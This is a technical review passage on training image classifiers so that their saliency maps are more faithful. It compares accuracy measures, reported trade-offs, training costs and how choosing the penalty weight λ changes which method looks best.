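When a paper reports that a method improved saliency maps with little loss of accuracy, "accuracy" can mean three things. It can be in-distribution accuracy, measured on test images where the shortcut matches the label as often as in training, or shifted accuracy, measured on images where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Some papers instead report the retrained network's agreement with the original, which is the share of images on which both make the same prediction, right or wrong.

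Suppose a task has ten equally common classes and a shortcut that matches the correct class 95% of the time. One network uses only the shortcut, while another uses only the core feature and is right 88% of the time.

| Network | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy with a random shortcut | Agreement with the shortcut network: in-distribution / random shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 95% | 10% | 100% / 100% |
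| Core feature only | 88% | 88% | 84% / 10% |

The agreement figures assume that the two cues fail independently. Replacing the first network with the second lowers accuracy by 7 points on one test and raises it by 78 on the other. The second network would make fewer mistakes overall if more than about 8% of the images in actual use had a random shortcut.

High agreement between the old and new networks' predictions is desirable if the aim is to explain a network already in use, because the new network's saliency maps can then be used in place of the old one's. If the aim is to repair the network, perfect agreement means the repair changed no predictions on the images compared.

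Shifted accuracy also depends on the test. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and spurious attribute. The shortcut network gets 0% by this measure because it is wrong whenever the shortcut points to the wrong class.

### When accuracy and better maps conflict

In the example, training on labels alone favours the shortcut. Only the shortcut predicts the label correctly in 11.4% of images, and only the core feature does in 4.4%, so a network with no other information lowers its prediction loss by following the shortcut whenever the two disagree. An explanation loss that ends this reliance will raise the prediction loss.

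Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained networks on everyday photographs to keep their saliency inside boxes around the objects. Saliency maps that fit the boxes better generally came with a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They explain that spurious features still helped at test time because the test photographs resembled the training ones, and the guided networks used less of that context.

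The same training raised accuracy on Waterbirds-100, where the usual backgrounds no longer match the birds at test time. With boxes for only 1% of the training images, it raised accuracy on water birds photographed on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. Guessing would get 50%, so the bias was still far from fully corrected.

Setting the gradient penalty's weight, λ, too high can also lower accuracy on every test, because a network can reduce the penalty to zero by giving the same probabilities for every image.

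Masking can also hide useful evidence. If saliency guided training masks a few pixels that distinguish two similar bird species, the network learns to classify without them and may confuse the species, no matter where the photographs come from.

Third, a model that is easy to explain because it can represent fewer functions may be less accurate. For example, if the label depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, a linear model can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Bhalla and colleagues say that models designed to be interpretable often predict less accurately because of this limited expressive power.

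But building explanations into a network doesn't always reduce its accuracy, as Rao and colleagues found when they also guided B-cos networks. When they trained on pixel-level maps, the B-cos network with the best-placed maps had 71.7% of its saliency inside the boxes and an F1 score of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Faithfulness and accuracy need not conflict when equally accurate networks can use different features. In the small colour images that Ross and colleagues used, either of two rules gave every label correctly, so a network could in principle switch rules without losing accuracy. Rao and colleagues also found guided networks that improved on both measures, including one in which saliency inside the boxes rose by 7.2 percentage points and F1 by 1.4. Debiased-CAM improved both the maps and accuracy on blurred images, but its student networks also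 received information from sharp images.

A method can also seem to preserve accuracy because it changed only the saliency map. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) examined text classifiers trained to put their saliency on words that people had marked. When the loss used a map that covered only part of the network's computation, training changed the map but not the features the classifier used. Training did restrict those features when the map followed the computation through all the layers, but classification tended to get worse.

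### What each method did to accuracy

The next table shows the main results for four methods that need no human annotation. "Submodular ranking" is Jiao and colleagues' method, which trains a network to use the same regions in the same order after an image is flipped.

| Method | Network and images | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency guided training, original paper | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | In-distribution accuracy | 92.0% → 91.5% |
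| Saliency guided training, original paper | VGG-16, 260 bird species | In-distribution accuracy | 96.6% → 96.9% |
| Saliency guided training, 2026 rerun | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | In-distribution accuracy | 94.6% → 92.8% |
| SaliencyDecor | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | In-distribution accuracy | 94.6% → 95.1% |
| Submodular ranking | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | In-distribution accuracy | 93.60% → 93.32% |
| Submodular ranking | ResNet-50, transformed ImageNet-1K | Accuracy on cropped, rotated, stretched and shrunken images | 73.47% → 74.02% |
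| Submodular ranking | ConvNeXt-B, transformed ImageNet-1K | The same | 78.10% → 78.43% |
| DiET | ResNet-18, Hard MNIST | Agreement with the original network | 99.6% |
| DiET | ResNet-18, patched X-rays | Agreement with the original network | 100% |
| DiET | ResNet-18, hair colour | Agreement with the original network | 99.5% |

These rows differ in network, images, baseline and quantity measured, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of them is a shifted accuracy in the sense used here, because no test broke the link between a known shortcut and the label.

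Saliency guided training did little harm to accuracy in its original paper. Ismail and colleagues found that accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +0.9 percentage points across three image and three text datasets, averaged over five runs. The largest gain was on film reviews, but that test set has only 200 texts, so the gain amounts to about two reviews.

Karkehabadi and colleagues found the 1.8-point loss on CIFAR-10 when they reran saliency guided training for comparison with SaliencyDecor. Their ordinary ResNet-18 was 2.6 points more accurate than the one in the original paper, a bigger difference than either paper found between ordinary and saliency guided training. A method may appear to reduce accuracy only when it is compared with a strong baseline. Karkehabadi and colleagues also found that saliency guided training slightly raised accuracy on object photographs from Caltech-101 (94.5%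 to 94.7%) and on birds (93.6% to 94.3%), so the loss on CIFAR-10 isn't typical even of their own 2026 results.

SaliencyDecor matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary training on every dataset. Whitening alone doesn't explain this result, because an earlier whitening method, decorrelated batch normalization, reached only 81.4% on CIFAR-10. The earlier method's drop in accuracy may come from how it applies whitening, since SaliencyDecor also whitens features.

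Karkehabadi and colleagues also compared settings by test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 95.12% with a quarter of the pixels masked, 94.75% with half and 94.96% with three quarters. The first two results differ by 37 of the 10,000 test images. Choosing the best of several settings on the test set tends to overstate a method's accuracy a little, which matters here because the method's lead over ordinary training is only 53 images.

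Submodular ranking lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 0.28 points, which is 14 images if the test used ImageNet's standard 50 validation images per class. The two earlier consistency methods lowered it by 1.66 and 1.00 points. On the full ImageNet-1K, submodular ranking raised the same type of network's accuracy to 82.58%, about 0.4 points above the 82.15% reached by ordinary fine-tuning alone. The network's accuracy before any further training was 81.44%, so measuring from there would overstate the gain from the new loss as 1.1 points. The earlier methods came within 0.1 points of submodular ranking's accuracy.

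The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also matters for harder images. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings, accuracy was 36.1% at the start, 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.9% after submodular ranking. This is better evidence of improvement than the results on transformed images, where the average gains were small and ConvNeXt-B did slightly worse on crops and rotations. On unaltered images, accuracy fell by 0.12 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for ConvNeXt-B.

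The near-perfect agreement between DiET's retrained networks and the originals is little evidence that the retrained networks are accurate. The original X-ray network relied entirely on the planted patch, so if the patch appeared on the other class instead, a retrained network that still agreed with the original would misclassify every image.

Agreement on ordinary images also doesn't guarantee agreement on other images. The retrained and original networks made the same prediction for 99.6% of clean Hard MNIST digits. With strong random noise added, the retrained network classified 61.0% of the digits correctly and the original 17.6%, so their predictions must have differed for at least 43% of them. The retrained network's maps would therefore be a poor guide to how the original classified noisy images.

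### Time and memory

An ordinary training step runs the network forward and backward once. Saliency guided training does this three times, once to find the low gradients and once each for the original and masked images. It should therefore take about three times as long, and Ismail and colleagues measured 75 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) against 24 for ordinary training. It also took slightly more epochs, 124 against 118, so the total was 155 minutes instead of 47, about 3.3 times as long. The method also needed twice the memory.

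| Method | Network and images | Ordinary training | With the method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency guided training | CIFAR-10 network, full training | 47 min | 155 min | 3.3 |
| Submodular ranking | ViT-B, ImageNet, one epoch | 2.6 h | 5.4 h | 2.1 |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM consistency | ViT-B, ImageNet, one epoch | 2.6 h | 5.4 h | 2.1 |
| Subset constraint with masks | CLIP, Saliency-Bench, one epoch | 43 s | 7 min 50 s | 10.9 |
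| Subset constraint with masks | ViT, Saliency-Bench, one epoch | 37 s | 2 min 42 s | 4.4 |

Fine-tuning a trained network can take less computing than training one from scratch. Ismail and colleagues needed 70 epochs to fine-tune on CIFAR-10, which would take about 88 minutes at the same speed. On MNIST, though, fine-tuning improved the saliency maps less than training from scratch did.

Submodular ranking tests many combinations of regions for each image. Jiao and colleagues cut the time per epoch from 11.6 hours to 5.4 by processing images in parallel, and they apply the loss only once every 20 steps. If the 5.4 hours already reflect that schedule, a step with the loss takes about 23 times as long as an ordinary step. Memory use rose only from 33.7 to 38.9 gigabytes. The contrastive method took the same time but needed 64.2 gigabytes, because it differentiates a gradient-based map a second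 time.

The subset constraint of Chen, Sun and colleagues also relies on a search, and although they apply it only once every ten steps, it needs the most computation of any method in the table. SGDrop, introduced in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), needs much less. It uses a saliency map to choose which internal features to hide during training, and takes about 33% longer than ordinary training.

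Karkehabadi and colleagues give no training times for SaliencyDecor. The method uses the same masking step as saliency guided training and adds whitening, so each epoch probably takes at least as long. Whitening 512 features in groups of 64 takes about an eighth as much computation as whitening them all together.

Bhalla and colleagues ran DiET on a single A100 graphics processor but don't report how long it took. The method optimises a separate mask for every training image over several rounds, so the amount of computation grows with the dataset. Their test with 1,500 images, about a sixth of the full training set, suggests that a sample may often be enough.

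The amount of computing also depends on which layer the map comes from. A pixel-level map requires a backward pass through every layer, while a map from a late layer requires only part of one. Rao and colleagues found that training on maps from later layers improved the pixel-level maps about as much as training on those maps directly, and was up to twice as fast.

All this extra computation happens during training. The finished networks classify images as fast as before, although a search-based saliency map still takes longer to compute than a gradient.

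### How the choice of λ decides which method wins

Most comparisons report each method at a single value of λ, and the rule for choosing that value can change which method ranks higher. The next table continues the ten-class example with two hypothetical methods.

| λ | Method A: in-distribution / shifted accuracy | Method B: in-distribution / shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% / 10% | 95% / 10% |
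| 0.1 | 94% / 45% | 93% / 30% |
| 1 | 91% / 60% | 90% / 75% |
| 10 | 70% / 65% | 88% / 88% |

Choosing the best nonzero λ by in-distribution accuracy gives 0.1 for both methods, and A then appears to handle the shift better, with 45% shifted accuracy to B's 30%. Choosing by shifted accuracy gives 10 for both, and B then leads by 88% to 65%. If λ = 0 is also allowed, choosing by in-distribution accuracy will make both methods look useless.

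Researchers use both rules. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) calls them in-distribution validation and "oracle" validation. Oracle validation uses labelled images from the shifted setting, so it relies on information that the method should ideally work without.

Even the right kind of validation data may be too scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with only two images from a minority group, where a long search can find a setting that classifies both correctly by chance. If each setting has a 50% chance of classifying each image correctly, and all outcomes are independent, a search over ten settings has a 94% chance of finding at least one that gets both right.

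A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) tested a method that reduces reliance on shortcuts without training on saliency maps. The gap in worst-group accuracy between the best and worst settings was about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars.

Jiao and colleagues report results at five values of λ on ImageNet-100, which makes it possible to check their choice.

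| λ | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Evidence inside the object box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| 0.01 | 93.46% | 0.29 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.683 |
| 0.50 | 93.16% | 0.27 | 0.641 | 0.664 |
| 1.00 | 92.82% | 0.34 | 0.706 | 0.710 |

They describe λ = 0.10 as a good balance and use it for their main results. But 0.01 did better on accuracy, stability and insertion, and only slightly worse on the share of evidence inside the box. Someone who cared only about the explanations would choose 1.00. The scores don't rise or fall smoothly with λ, so some of these differences are probably noise. They ran the two earlier consistency methods at only one weight each, so those methods' larger losses on ImageNet-100 might shrink with tuning.

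*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes an explicit rule for this compromise. The user sets the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, then takes the setting with the best explanation score within that limit. For stability in the table above, a limit of 0.2 points gives λ = 0.01, and a limit of 1 point gives λ = 1.00. Users with different needs can reasonably choose different settings, but only if the paper reports them all.

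Rao and colleagues keep a set of networks instead of choosing one. They train at three values of λ, save the network after each epoch, and discard any network that another matches or beats on every measure and clearly beats on at least one. The remaining networks form a Pareto front. In the table above, comparing only accuracy and stability leaves λ = 0, 0.01 and 1.00 on the front. Adding the share of evidence inside the box as a third measure puts λ = 0.10 on it too.

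Their fronts also show that the best explanation loss depends on the metric used to score the saliency map. A loss that rewards saliency anywhere inside the box gave the best attribution mass, while one that pushes saliency to fill the box gave the best intersection over union.

In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained four networks to detect 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays, with a penalty on Grad-CAM saliency outside the boxes that radiologists had drawn. They tried eleven penalty weights from 0 to 1, and most of the improvement in the saliency maps came at the first nonzero weight.

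| Network | Saliency inside the boxes at weights 0 / 0.1 / 1 | F1 at weights 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% / 55.3% / 62.5% | 0.690 / 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% / 43.3% / 55.1% | 0.617 / 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% / 42.2% / 40.3% | 0.632 / 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% / 44.6% / 57.0% | 0.683 / 0.699 |

For ViT-B/32, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 made the maps slightly worse. Precision at a weight of 1 was 0.561, compared with 0.675 without guidance, so someone who tested only that weight might conclude that the method doesn't suit this network. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration once, so the dip could also be due to chance.

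F1 is more informative here than the share of images with every label correct, because it gives no credit for correctly reporting that an abnormality is absent. Of the 1,500 test X-rays, 1,060 show none of the 14 abnormalities, so a network that never reported one would get every label right on 70.7% of the images. The unguided ViT-B/16 did so on only slightly more, 71.5%.

A useful evaluation would plot in-distribution accuracy, accuracy under distribution shift, agreement with the original network and a measure of the saliency map's faithfulness at every λ, including zero. The network at λ = 0 should get as much extra training as the others, since ordinary fine-tuning can account for much of an apparent gain. The evaluation should also cover more than one dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that for five of eight datasets, the method that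 did best on the most similar benchmark outperformed the one with the best average over all benchmarks.

Producing a curve like this with five values of λ and five runs for each requires 25 training runs. Each takes 3.3 times as long as an ordinary run, so together they take as long as about 82 ordinary runs. Rao and colleagues save the network after every epoch, which gives many more points on the curve for almost no extra training time but doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.
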